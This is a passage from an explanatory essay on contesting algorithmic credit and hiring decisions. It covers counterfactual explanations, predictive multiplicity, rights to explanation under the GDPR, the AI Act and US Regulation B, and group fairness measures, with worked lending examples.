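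Freiesleben and colleagues call such findings a weak signal, because most models make errors somewhere. This is a little too dismissive in the case of counterfactuals, where their own proof narrows the error down to one of two known cases. It is harder to establish that the two cases deserve the same decision. Any threshold separates some people who are nearly identical, and a lender may have a good reason to refuse someone aged 17 and approve someone aged 18.

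### Errors in the record

A decision is easier to contest when the bank has the facts wrong. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records show too high a ratio of debt to income. The figure might be out of date, or a clerk might have mistyped it. If the bank writes to her that a ratio below some value would have been enough, and she knows that hers is already below it, she has found the error. But other counterfactuals are also true of her case, and the bank might instead send her one about the size of her deposit, which would not reveal the error.

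Huang and Grote suggest a simpler check, in which the bank shows her its record and asks whether it is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues would also give her what-if access, which would let her run the model on a limited number of inputs of her choice. She could enter the correct ratio and see whether the decision changes.

If it does, they prove that the original decision was epistemically incorrect, provided the model decides correctly when it has the right data. Aisha can't verify that condition, but the bank can hardly dispute it without casting doubt on its own model, so she has a strong argument against the bank.

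### Disagreement among equally good models

Even if the record is accurate, the model may be questionable. Engineers make many choices when they train a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. Other choices would have produced other models with about the same overall accuracy, and some of these might have approved our applicant. When models that the data support equally well disagree about one person, the disagreement is called predictive multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports such disagreement about individual patients across several medical tasks.

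Freiesleben and colleagues turn this disagreement into a lower bound on the chance of error. Suppose the bank trains ten equally supported models, and seven refuse the applicant while three approve her. One of the two decisions is epistemically correct, though nobody knows which. If it is approval, seven models are wrong about her. If it is refusal, three are. A model drawn at random from the ten is therefore wrong about her with a probability of at least

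$$\min(0.7,\;0.3)=0.3.$$

The theorem concerns a draw from all the models the bank's training process could have produced. Ten models give only an estimate of this bound, and the estimate is too low on average.

The 0.3 is an average over the models the bank could have drawn, not the probability that this particular refusal is wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, the bank drew one of the seven models that are right about her, and there is nothing to reverse. The figure would also be 0.3 if the bank had drawn one of the other three and approved her. And because the bound can never exceed 0.5, it can't show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. Freiesleben and colleagues list multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can warrant a reversal, but the bound alone justifies only a review of the decision.

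Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, recommend the same minority share as a measure of how reliable a model is for one person. They call it the conflict ratio, and advise organisations to involve human oversight when it is high. They examined more than two million small decision trees for COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. All the trees scored close to the best one, but for about 52% of people, at least one tree gave a different prediction from the others. Because one tree was enough to count, we can't tell from this figure how many people face anything like a seven-to-three split.

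For most types of model, nobody can list every comparable model, so the result depends on how the bank builds its sample. In an experiment with artificial data, Frohnapfel and colleagues set the correct answer at random, with even odds, for half the cases, so good models should split evenly on them. Ten thousand trees trained on the same 8,000 records mostly failed to show this split, but 200 trees, each trained on a different random resample of the records, came close. Freiesleben and colleagues define comparable models as ones trained on the same dataset, so their version may understate the disagreement. A conflict ratio of zero may only mean that the bank didn't vary its models enough.

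Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that large disagreements between two models can be resolved. Their procedure finds a large group of people for whom one model predicts clearly higher probabilities than the other. Suppose the first model predicts on average that 90% of the group will repay, the second predicts 60%, and 62% actually repaid. The first model is clearly wrong about this group, so the procedure lowers its predictions for them and looks for another group. Each correction makes the corrected model more accurate, and the process stops when the models disagree substantially about at most a small share of people. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested the procedure on five datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit, and the models' predictions became almost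 identical.

A bank that could have done this can't easily defend the claim that it simply had to pick a model. Some applicants would still have a complaint, though. If two models give an applicant probabilities of 0.79 and 0.81, they nearly agree, but with a threshold of 0.8 one refuses the applicant and the other approves. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that such disagreement is greatest near decision boundaries and disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

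### Facts the model never considered

In another of Huang and Grote's cases, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and that the risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. This pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern may not apply to him even if it holds for most vegans.

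The counterfactual helps Yaojun by showing him which pattern to argue against, but it doesn't give him the argument. He needs to know about diet, anaemia and his own disorder to see that the prediction is probably wrong. If the hospital had sent him a counterfactual about sleep instead, it would have helped him less.

Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence, meaning features outside the model that would change the epistemically correct decision if considered. For example, a student accused of cheating might produce her handwritten notes and early drafts. The model may have been right given its inputs, but the school's own principle is to punish only students who actually cheated, so it should look at the drafts.

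To support this, they offer a proof that decisions based on more features produce no more normative errors on average, if the predictions are as good as the features allow. The proof holds for a threshold of one half, but not for every threshold. Suppose a bank with a threshold of 0.8 approves 200 people, of whom 179 will repay. New evidence divides them into 100 people who will all repay and 100 of whom 79 will. The bank now refuses the second group, and its wrong decisions rise from 21 to 79. But a threshold of 0.8 makes sense if a bad loan costs the bank four times as much as a missed good one, and on that scale the cost of its errors falls from 84 to 79. More evidence therefore serves the bank's aims, but it can leave more creditworthy people without a loan.

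An applicant who submits new facts also has to argue for how much they should count, because the bank has no model that includes them. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to end in negotiation. The bank will know that applicants send only the facts that help them, and may give those facts less weight.

### Many true counterfactuals and who chooses among them

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out complaints about discrimination, since a decision can be epistemically correct and still discriminate. Huang and Grote start with such complaints, and their first case is that of Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. A lawsuit argued that the tests were irrelevant to the work and led to the rejection of people with certain mental health conditions.

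Behm's case depends on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly on the test. If this is false, he can't say that he was denied the job because of the test. If it is true, he must still show that he scored badly because of his illness and that the illness didn't matter for the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. Another applicant could receive the same counterfactual but have no such reports.

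Sometimes a counterfactual is almost enough to contest a decision. Huang and Grote describe Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. The extra year is the smaller change by the employer's measure of distance, so a standard search would report it. They argue that Kenji may rely on the counterfactual about race instead, because employers may not use race and because any measure of the smallest change is open to dispute. The objection about nearby errors doesn't apply to his complaint either, because he objects to the part his race played in his own rejection. He doesn't have to prove that he was the best candidate. Whether the employer treats a whole group worse is a separate, statistical question.

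Both statements about Kenji are true because he can cross the decision boundary at many points. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem, a name that other researchers use for disagreement among models. The problem gets worse when features combine. Suppose a woman who isn't white falls five points short of an interview, and the model adds three points for being white and three for being a man. Changing either feature alone would not get her the interview, but changing both would. With $n$ yes-or-no features that an employer is not allowed to use, there are $2^n-1$ combinations of changes to check, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

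An employer that must provide only one counterfactual can therefore choose a convenient one. If it truthfully tells Kenji about the extra year, he will probably get more experience. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, warn about this kind of choice and would require explanations that aim at understanding. Huang and Grote reply that even such explanations are not enough for contesting a decision. Race may not be the main reason for Kenji's rejection, so an honest account of the main reason could leave it out.

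### Letting the person ask the questions

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several counterfactual questions of their own. Kenji could ask about his race, and Behm about the personality test. This is what-if access again, used to look for improper reasons as well as wrong data. Kenji can't work out which rule an employer uses from a few dozen answers, but he needs only one that shows his race changed the result. If no answer shows this, he still can't be sure that race played no part, because he may not have asked about the combination that mattered.

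*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out a detailed version in which anyone who receives an adverse decision can run up to 50 queries on the model that made it. In an invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 but needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal, in which the employer must justify the difference, but doesn't automatically reverse the decision. Stewart estimates that standard tests for protected characteristics would use 10 to 15 queries. Testing all the combinations of six yes-or-no features would take 63, which is over the limit, so she would have to choose which ones to try.

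Stewart also surveyed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people who didn't won 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation they had received made little difference. Stewart warns that these figures almost certainly reflect which cases reach court, since lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. Some of the gap may also come from the coding, which was all done by one researcher who, in borderline cases, counted plaintiffs as having evidence if they could make specific, testable claims.

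People may not know what to ask. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but might not have connected it with a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore propose model cards, short documents that describe how a model performs, with a summary of the features that matter most on average. They also recommend case workers who have legal, statistical and specialist knowledge and could suggest useful questions and help people interpret the answers.

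All this is a much greater burden than sending a letter. Case workers must be paid, and every query increases the risks to trade secrets and privacy. The number of queries therefore has to be limited, which also limits the search for errors. People who learn how a model works may adjust their applications to suit it, and Huang and Grote worry that people who are already privileged will find this easiest. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) treat such behaviour as normal and design the decision policy and the explanations together to allow for it.

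Stewart notes that a company could also cheat by making its model discriminate except during these tests, and suggests unannounced audits and penalties like those for emissions fraud. Many companies may refuse to allow the tests. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, doubted that firms concerned about gaming and intellectual property would give people much freedom to explore their models.

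### Enough for a review or enough for a reversal

The two 2026 papers on contestability set different standards of proof, which explains some of their apparent disagreement about counterfactuals. Huang and Grote ask only for evidence that an error is a serious possibility, which is enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence that should lead the decision-maker to reverse its decision.

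The German Credit applicant can't show that she deserved the loan. But if she and her counterfactual should have received the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, which seems to be enough reason for someone to review her file. The same goes for the applicant whom three out of ten models would approve. Aisha can meet the higher standard if using the correct ratio changes the result, because the bank then has no reason of its own to stand by the refusal.

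The lower standard suits people who have little access to the system but is easier to overuse. If one model with a different prediction were enough for a review, about half the people in the COMPAS data would qualify. An institution that can't review that many cases needs a cut-off for the conflict ratio, and Frohnapfel and colleagues don't recommend one.

A review also shifts the burden of justification to the employer. Kenji only has to show that his race changed the result. The employer must then explain why race should have changed it or withdraw the decision, and no counterfactual can provide that explanation.

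## When must the rationale behind a decision be given?

An employer that has to defend the part race played in a rejection needs a reason for its rule. A bank may need one too, even if it has done nothing suspicious. Suppose the applicant in North agrees that she earns £30,000 and believes the bank when it tells her that £45,000 would have been enough. Her record contains no mistake and the bank applied its rule correctly, but she still wants to know why it uses that rule.

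### Why income, why £45,000 and whose goal

She might be asking why income counts at all. The bank could answer with evidence, perhaps that higher-earning borrowers in North have repaid more often in the past.

Or she might be asking why the line is at £45,000. Suppose the bank earns $G$ on a loan that a customer repays and loses $L$ on one that she doesn't. If she repays with probability $p$, the bank expects to come out ahead when $pG$ is greater than $(1-p)L$, which means when

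$$p>\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

If a default costs a bank four times as much as a good loan earns, the bank should lend only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Its income cutoff should be £45,000 if 80% of people on that income repay and the share rises with income. A bank that charged more interest, so that a default cost only twice as much as a good loan earned, would lend to anyone whose chance of repaying was above 67%. It might then approve people on £38,000, although their chance of repaying is the same at both banks.

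She might also be asking why the bank judges her by expected profit. A credit union might accept losses on some loans to serve its poorer members. The bank can't answer her with repayment data, because people at the bank chose the goal before anyone fitted a model to the data.

The counterfactual in her letter would be true whatever the bank's answers were, and even if it had none. If the bank used Rule B, it could describe the gap between £50,000 and £80,000 exactly and send everyone in it a correct counterfactual. But unless those people repay less often, the formula is no reason to refuse them.

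### Rules that people can follow but can't justify

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two complaints about learned models. A model is inscrutable if it is too complicated for people to work out what it would do with a given input. It is nonintuitive if people can see which relationships it relies on but not why those relationships should hold. A clear description of the rules solves the first problem, but the second requires an explanation of why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas found that credit laws, data protection law and the technical methods for explaining models dealt almost entirely with the first.

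One of their examples is a study of employees, which found that people who had installed a browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could turn this into a rule that anyone can understand, and a rejected applicant could receive a simple counterfactual about her browser, but she would still not know what browsers have to do with the work.

People usually bridge this gap by intuition. When researchers found that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background, nobody needed a further argument to see that it had learned the wrong thing. But people easily come up with intuitive explanations, and this one would have seemed just as convincing with the animals swapped. Selbst and Barocas admit that they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they checked the original paper.

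Intuition doesn't help people judge a pattern that is merely strange. Selbst and Barocas imagine a model that predicts complications from pneumonia partly from whether the patient has had skin cancer. A doctor couldn't explain the connection but would be wrong to dismiss it for that reason, since machine learning is valuable partly because it finds true patterns that nobody would have guessed. Insisting on causes instead of correlations wouldn't solve the problem, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as surprising.

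Some legal scholars would forbid rules that nobody can explain in certain cases. If a hiring model disadvantages a protected group and nobody can tell why a feature predicts good work, they would presume that the feature is a proxy for membership in the group. Selbst and Barocas object that some unknown but legitimate trait might explain the connection. They would instead ask for documentation of how the developers built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under.

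The employer might show that the browser pattern also held for people it hired later, and that predictions got worse without it. This would give the rejected applicant a rationale, though a thin one, because she would know why the employer trusts the pattern but nobody would know why the pattern exists. Even careful documentation would not settle whether that is a good enough reason to turn her down.

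Selbst and Barocas also criticise counterfactual explanations for taking decisions as given. Such explanations show people how to do better under the existing rules, which shifts responsibility for bad results from the designers of the system to the people it affects.

### The biggest mark against you and the easiest thing to change

US credit law takes a different approach, in which a lender must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* compares these reasons with counterfactuals. The official interpretation of the rules suggests a way to find them, which is to look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires 60:

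| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | −2 |
| Unpaid debts | 10 | 25 | −15 |
| Years in current job | 25 | 13 | +12 |
| Total | 55 | 60 | −5 |

The principal reason is her debts, which lower her score far more than anything else. But if a modest pay rise would give her the five points she lacks, the nearest counterfactual may be about her income and not mention her debts. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan regard the principal reason as closer to a justification and the counterfactual as practical advice.

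A principal reason is still only part of a rationale, because it identifies what the lender held against her but not why unpaid debts should lower her score by 15 points. The lender doesn't have to tell her in which direction a factor counted either. It may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that her residence was too short.

Both methods also depend on choices that somebody could be asked to defend, such as how to measure distance. If the lender offers several interest rates, it must decide which one the counterfactual should lead to, and it could pick the most profitable.

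The advice may also fail because real actions often change several features at once. If someone who is advised to earn more moves to a better-paid job, her years in the current job reset to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. If she had stayed and waited for a raise, a smaller increase might have been enough, because her years in the job would also have gone up.

### What people need reasons for

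*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases such a right on "informed self-advocacy", which is people's ability to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. can do none of this because nobody will tell him the charge or the law.

Different tasks call for different explanations. To plan, people need to know the rules and what generally causes the outcomes that the rules reward. For a loan, they need to know what generally helps people repay, which is different from knowing what input would change one model's decision. To influence or challenge a rule, they need what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons in its favour.

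She illustrates this with an Australian government algorithm that looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six. The algorithm would assume that they had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had earned nothing. A letter could truthfully tell them that they would have owed nothing if their yearly income had been lower. But if they knew the general rule, they and everyone else with seasonal jobs could see that it assumes steady work.

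Vredenburgh considers whether evidence of unfairness could replace reasons. Kyle Behm learned from a friend that he had scored badly on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint, but most people in his position don't have a lawyer in the family. An applicant can also dispute an employer's reason for rejecting her only if she knows what it is. If she hears that she was rejected because of her credit score, she may still not know that the employer was using it as a measure of trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful whether credit scores measure that at all.

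Vredenburgh limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, because those institutions can coerce them or control goods they need. On this view, a state benefits office must give its reasons to the people it deals with, but a website that recommends films probably doesn't have to. She leaves open exactly how far the right extends in private markets such as employment.

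Her account is least convincing on cost. An explanation has to be simple enough to understand and accurate enough to use, but tailoring one to each person would be expensive. She therefore asks for a high-level description of the rules and free expert help in using it. She also accepts that a simpler set of rules may be used to explain a complex model's decision. But if a bank uses Rule B and explains Rule A, the man in North who was refused on £60,000 will get good reasons for a rule that the bank didn't apply to him.

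### What a refused customer can demand under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to explain the rule they actually used. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues read the GDPR as containing no duty to convey a system's internal logic. But in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that people do have a right to an explanation.

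A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that suggested very good credit and told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this insufficient. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have had to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

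The Court of Justice held that a woman assessed by a company's automated system was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. If the company's actual assessment differed from the result of the equal weighting it had described, the company had to explain how it reached the actual assessment.

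A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally put trade secrets first. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, welcomes this as a first step but notes that consumers still have no direct right to the weights in their credit scores.

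### Would a counterfactual be enough for the Court?

Paragraph 62 of the judgment seems to help companies that would rather send counterfactuals. For profiling of this kind, the Austrian court may find an explanation "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" if it tells the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company could argue that one counterfactual does this.

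The rest of the judgment makes that argument difficult. The paragraph concerns whether an explanation is clear enough, and it describes an option that the national court "could, inter alia" choose. The preceding paragraphs set out the required content. Under paragraph 61, the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. Our applicant's letter mentions only income, so under Rule C she wouldn't learn that the bank had also used her region. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment repeats the requirement about procedure and principles but doesn't mention changed data.

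A court might well accept an account of how changes in each kind of data would have affected the result. A single counterfactual seems insufficient unless the system uses only one piece of personal data or the company lists the others separately. The judgment doesn't expressly settle the point, and summaries of it differ. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that customers must understand how the company used their data as well as which data it used, but the release is not binding. The commentary on credit reference agencies treats information about the effect of changes in the data as compulsory, although paragraph 62 of the judgment uses the word "could".

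The judgment takes the applicant closer to an explanation of system functionality than to one of rationale. It quotes official guidelines under which a company should find simple ways to convey "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in the decision. The word "or" may allow a company to give only the criteria. The bank would have to reveal that people in South need a higher income, but perhaps not why. The applicant could reply that the Court wants people to understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it. She could also argue that "principles" must mean more than a list of inputs, but the Court didn't decide how much more.

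### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The GDPR right covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of certain high-risk systems, including many used for credit scoring and hiring. Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its capabilities and limitations. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand those limitations, notice when they are relying on the system too much, and override it. Neither article entitles an applicant to an explanation, but a bank will struggle to explain the system to applicants if its staff don't understand it.

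Article 86 lets the applicant herself ask the organisation to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". She can do so if a decision based on such a system significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. This could help someone who was refused a loan by an officer who had looked at a score. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. "Main elements" sounds more like the principal reasons for the decision than a defence of the rule behind it.

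The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, has delayed much of this. As the *National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Articles 13 and 14 are among the postponed duties. It is less clear whether Article 86 is delayed too, because it is in a different chapter but depends on the postponed rules about which systems count as high-risk, so an applicant would be unwise to rely on it alone before December 2027.

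### What American lenders must still tell people

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 introduced the duty to give specific reasons to applicants who are refused credit. Its aims were to educate consumers and prevent discrimination. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and saying only that the applicant fell short of the required score isn't enough. In practice, lenders give up to four reasons. A sample form offers 24 to choose from, such as "length of employment".

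Lenders whose models rely on unusual data can avoid giving their actual reasons by ticking the nearest item on a ready-made list. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued two documents to prevent this. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders can't use an algorithm's complexity to excuse not giving specific reasons. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023), *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) said that lenders may not rely on the sample list when its reasons don't accurately reflect why they refused someone.

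The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act, Regulation B or the official interpretation, which still requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal. A lender that ticks "length of employment" when its model's decision was based on something else therefore still breaks the rules, but applicants can no longer cite current federal guidance that applies those rules to AI.

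The duties in force or on the way differ in who receives the information and what it covers:

| Duty | Who receives the information | What it must cover | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person affected, on request | Procedure and principles actually applied | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | How to interpret the output, and the system's limits | Postponed |
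| AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | What they need in order to monitor and override it | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Start date open to argument |
| US Regulation B | The refused credit applicant | Specific principal reasons | In force, without the two circulars |

None of these duties clearly requires a bank to justify its choice of £45,000, so a bank could comply with all of them without answering the applicant's original question.

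### Rights to evidence and records of reasons

Two proposals from 2026 would give people more. Stewart, whose plan to let people query a model is covered under contesting decisions, argues that an explanation is of little use to someone who can't check it. This is one of five ways a challenge can fail. In the other four, people get no explanation, have evidence but nowhere to take it, face an appeal body with no standards for deciding who is right, or win but nobody corrects the decision.

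What Stewart calls evidentiary rights would solve the problem of checking by letting our applicant see, in more detail than one letter could give, how the bank's decision depends on her data. But she would also need a standard to judge the results by, and more queries wouldn't supply one. Six of Stewart's legal cases, all about online platforms, illustrate this. The people who brought them had full access to evidence about the algorithms, but all six cases failed because American law shields platforms from liability for much of what they do with users' content.

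The other proposal, in *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), concerns the reasons themselves and starts from the law on public authorities. American courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones, since these could be rationalisations after the fact. EU institutions also have a general duty to state their reasons. Brandes asks what a record would have to contain if other organisations followed the same principle. The record would have to be true, and someone who had only the record and the items it cites would have to be able to explain the decision, see what it may and may not be used for, work through it again or learn why that is impossible, and challenge it.

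Brandes tried the idea on 25 real notices from online platforms telling users that their content had been restricted. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule that the platform cited. Those users were in much the same position as our applicant, who knows which rule the bank applied to her but not the reasoning behind it. The exact number is somewhat uncertain because a language model did the coding, although Brandes checked it.

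Software can check only a little of this. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each with one defect. A standard format check caught every version missing a required field and none of the others. It accepted a record whose fields for the rule and the way to challenge it were empty. A complete but false record passes every automatic check, so somebody has to compare records with what happened.

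Timing matters especially for learned models because a bank makes its important choices before any applicant appears, when it decides what to predict, which data to use and where to set the threshold. If it writes down its reasons only after an applicant complains, neither she nor a court can easily tell whether those reasons played any part in the choices. A record from the day the bank set the £60,000 threshold for South would show either the default figures it relied on or that it had none. Brandes didn't design the format for approving models, but the requirement is easy to apply to that task.

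### Do people have to meet the same standard?

Long before there were models, bank managers often refused people loans without giving reasons. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues suspect a double standard. Nobody can inspect the brain of a judge or a manager, and we accept the reasons they offer even though people are often wrong about what influenced them. It therefore seems unfair to demand a full account of a machine's inner workings.

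This is a good argument against asking for too much detail. The Court of Justice reached a similar result on different grounds when it held that a formula or a list of every step would be no use to a customer. The argument is much weaker against asking for a rationale, because we do expect judges to give reasons. Zerilli himself, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, concentrates on explanations meant to justify automated decisions.

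Several writers deny that there is a double standard. Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and Agency*, hold that we have a general moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect us and that we don't understand, whoever or whatever makes them. Vredenburgh applies her argument to bureaucracies as well as algorithms. In the United States, the duty to give reasons for refusing credit applies whether a manager or a computer made the decision.

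European law does treat machines differently, however. Someone refused a loan by an officer acting on a hunch can't use Article 15(1)(h), because the decision wasn't automated. Stewart offers three reasons for treating algorithms as a special case: they repeat the same decision across thousands of people, nobody can cross-examine them, and their exact scores make them easy to test. These are good reasons for a right to run tests, but weaker ones for excusing human decision-makers, since a bank whose clerks follow a written rulebook also repeats its decisions thousands of times. It would be more consistent to ask for the rationale behind the rulebook too.

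Other critics doubt the right itself. According to a summary by the research group MINT, *No Right to an Explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The argument fits some cases, such as Aisha's. Her bank had the wrong debt figure, so she needed a correction and didn't need the reasoning behind its lending policy. This supports limiting the right to cases where someone disputes the rule or where the decision-maker has to defend its use of a suspect feature, but it is no defence for a bank that has no reason for its rule.

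Taylor argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the moral case for explanations often calls for reasons, and that opaque systems may be unable to provide any. She recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. But the bank's staff can provide some of the reasons. They chose the goal, the data and the threshold, and they can explain those choices however opaque the model is.

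That leaves the patterns the model learned from data. If the model lowers applicants' scores for some feature and nobody knows why that feature predicts default, the bank can only report that the pattern has held so far and that it has decided to rely on it. That may be reason enough for a small overdraft, but for a mortgage or a prison sentence, many people would want a model whose patterns someone can defend, even if it predicted slightly less well. Judging the system by its outcomes would still require a rationale, because someone must decide which outcomes are good and defend that choice. It would also require records of how the bank treated many applicants, which an explanation addressed to one of them doesn't contain.

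## Why does testing for discrimination need evidence about groups?

Suppose 100 people in North and 100 in South apply to a bank that uses Rule C, which approves applicants with incomes of £45,000 or more in North and £60,000 or more in South. In each region, 40 applicants earn less than £45,000, 30 earn from £45,000 to just under £60,000, and 30 earn £60,000 or more. The bank approves 60 people in North and 30 in South.

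The system can still send every refused applicant a true counterfactual about income alone. The 40 people it refuses in North learn that £45,000 would have been enough, and the 70 it refuses in South learn that they needed £60,000. None of the 110 letters mentions region. Someone who compared letters from both regions might notice the two figures, but a more complicated model could produce a different figure for nearly everyone. Counting approvals by region reveals the gap immediately. Wachter and colleagues wrote that large-scale statistics would probably uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

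### Three ways to compare two groups

The bank might reply that people in South default more often on the same income. Approval counts can't show whether that is true, so an auditor also needs to know who repays. Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, reprints a 2018 paper by Joshua Loftus and colleagues that defines the common measures. Let $A$ be a person's group, $\hat Y=1$ mean that the bank approves them, and $Y=1$ mean that they would repay.

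A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable decision, $P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)$, which here is the loan. If the rates are equal, the model satisfies demographic parity. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses a looser standard for hiring: each group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. South's rate is only 50% of North's.

Comparing error rates across groups means comparing people who would behave in the same way. Equalised odds requires $P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a,Y=y)$ to be the same in North and South, both for people who would repay and for people who wouldn't. So someone who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in South as in North.

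Calibration conditions on the decision $\hat Y$ instead of the outcome $Y$, and compares $P(Y=1\mid A=a,\hat Y=y)$ across groups. It tests whether an approval or a refusal implies the same probability that $Y=1$ in both groups. If the model outputs scores, the test compares people from each group who have the same score.

Suppose 64 of the 100 people in North would repay, including 48 of the 60 whom the bank approves and 26 of the 30 highest earners. South could resemble North, or its people could default more often:

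| | North | South, if people repay as in North | South, if they default more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of 100 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Would repay, out of 100 | 64 | 64 | 52 |
| Good payers who get a loan | 75% | 41% | 46% |
| Approved people who repay | 80% | 87% | 80% |
| Refused people who would have repaid | 40% | 54% | 40% |

If people in South repay as often as people in North, the bank turns away most of South's good payers. The borrowers it accepts there are safer than its borrowers in North, which suggests that it holds South to a higher standard. If people in South default more often, the bank's decisions are calibrated, and it has some reason for Rule C. But a good payer in South is still much less likely to get a loan than one in North.

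Changing the numbers would not remove this conflict. Loftus and colleagues cite proofs that a model can't satisfy both equalised odds and calibration except in special cases, such as when it makes no errors or both groups repay at the same rate. The conflict became well known through COMPAS, a score used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it violated equalised odds between races, and its developer, Northpointe, answered that it was calibrated. Both can be true, so someone has to decide which measure matters for the decision and defend that choice.

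The measures also depend on how accurate and complete the recorded outcomes are. If the police are more likely to accuse people from minorities of breaking parole, a model can reproduce that bias and still satisfy equalised odds or calibration. Lenders never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid, so an auditor can count approvals but must estimate the share of good payers whom the lender turned away.

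### Discrimination without a protected feature

Ethnicity usually has special protection in law, though region may not. Suppose 90 of the applicants in South and 10 of those in North belong to an ethnic minority, and their incomes are spread the same way as everyone else's. The bank then approves 33 of the 100 minority applicants and 57 of the other 100, even if it has never recorded anyone's ethnicity.

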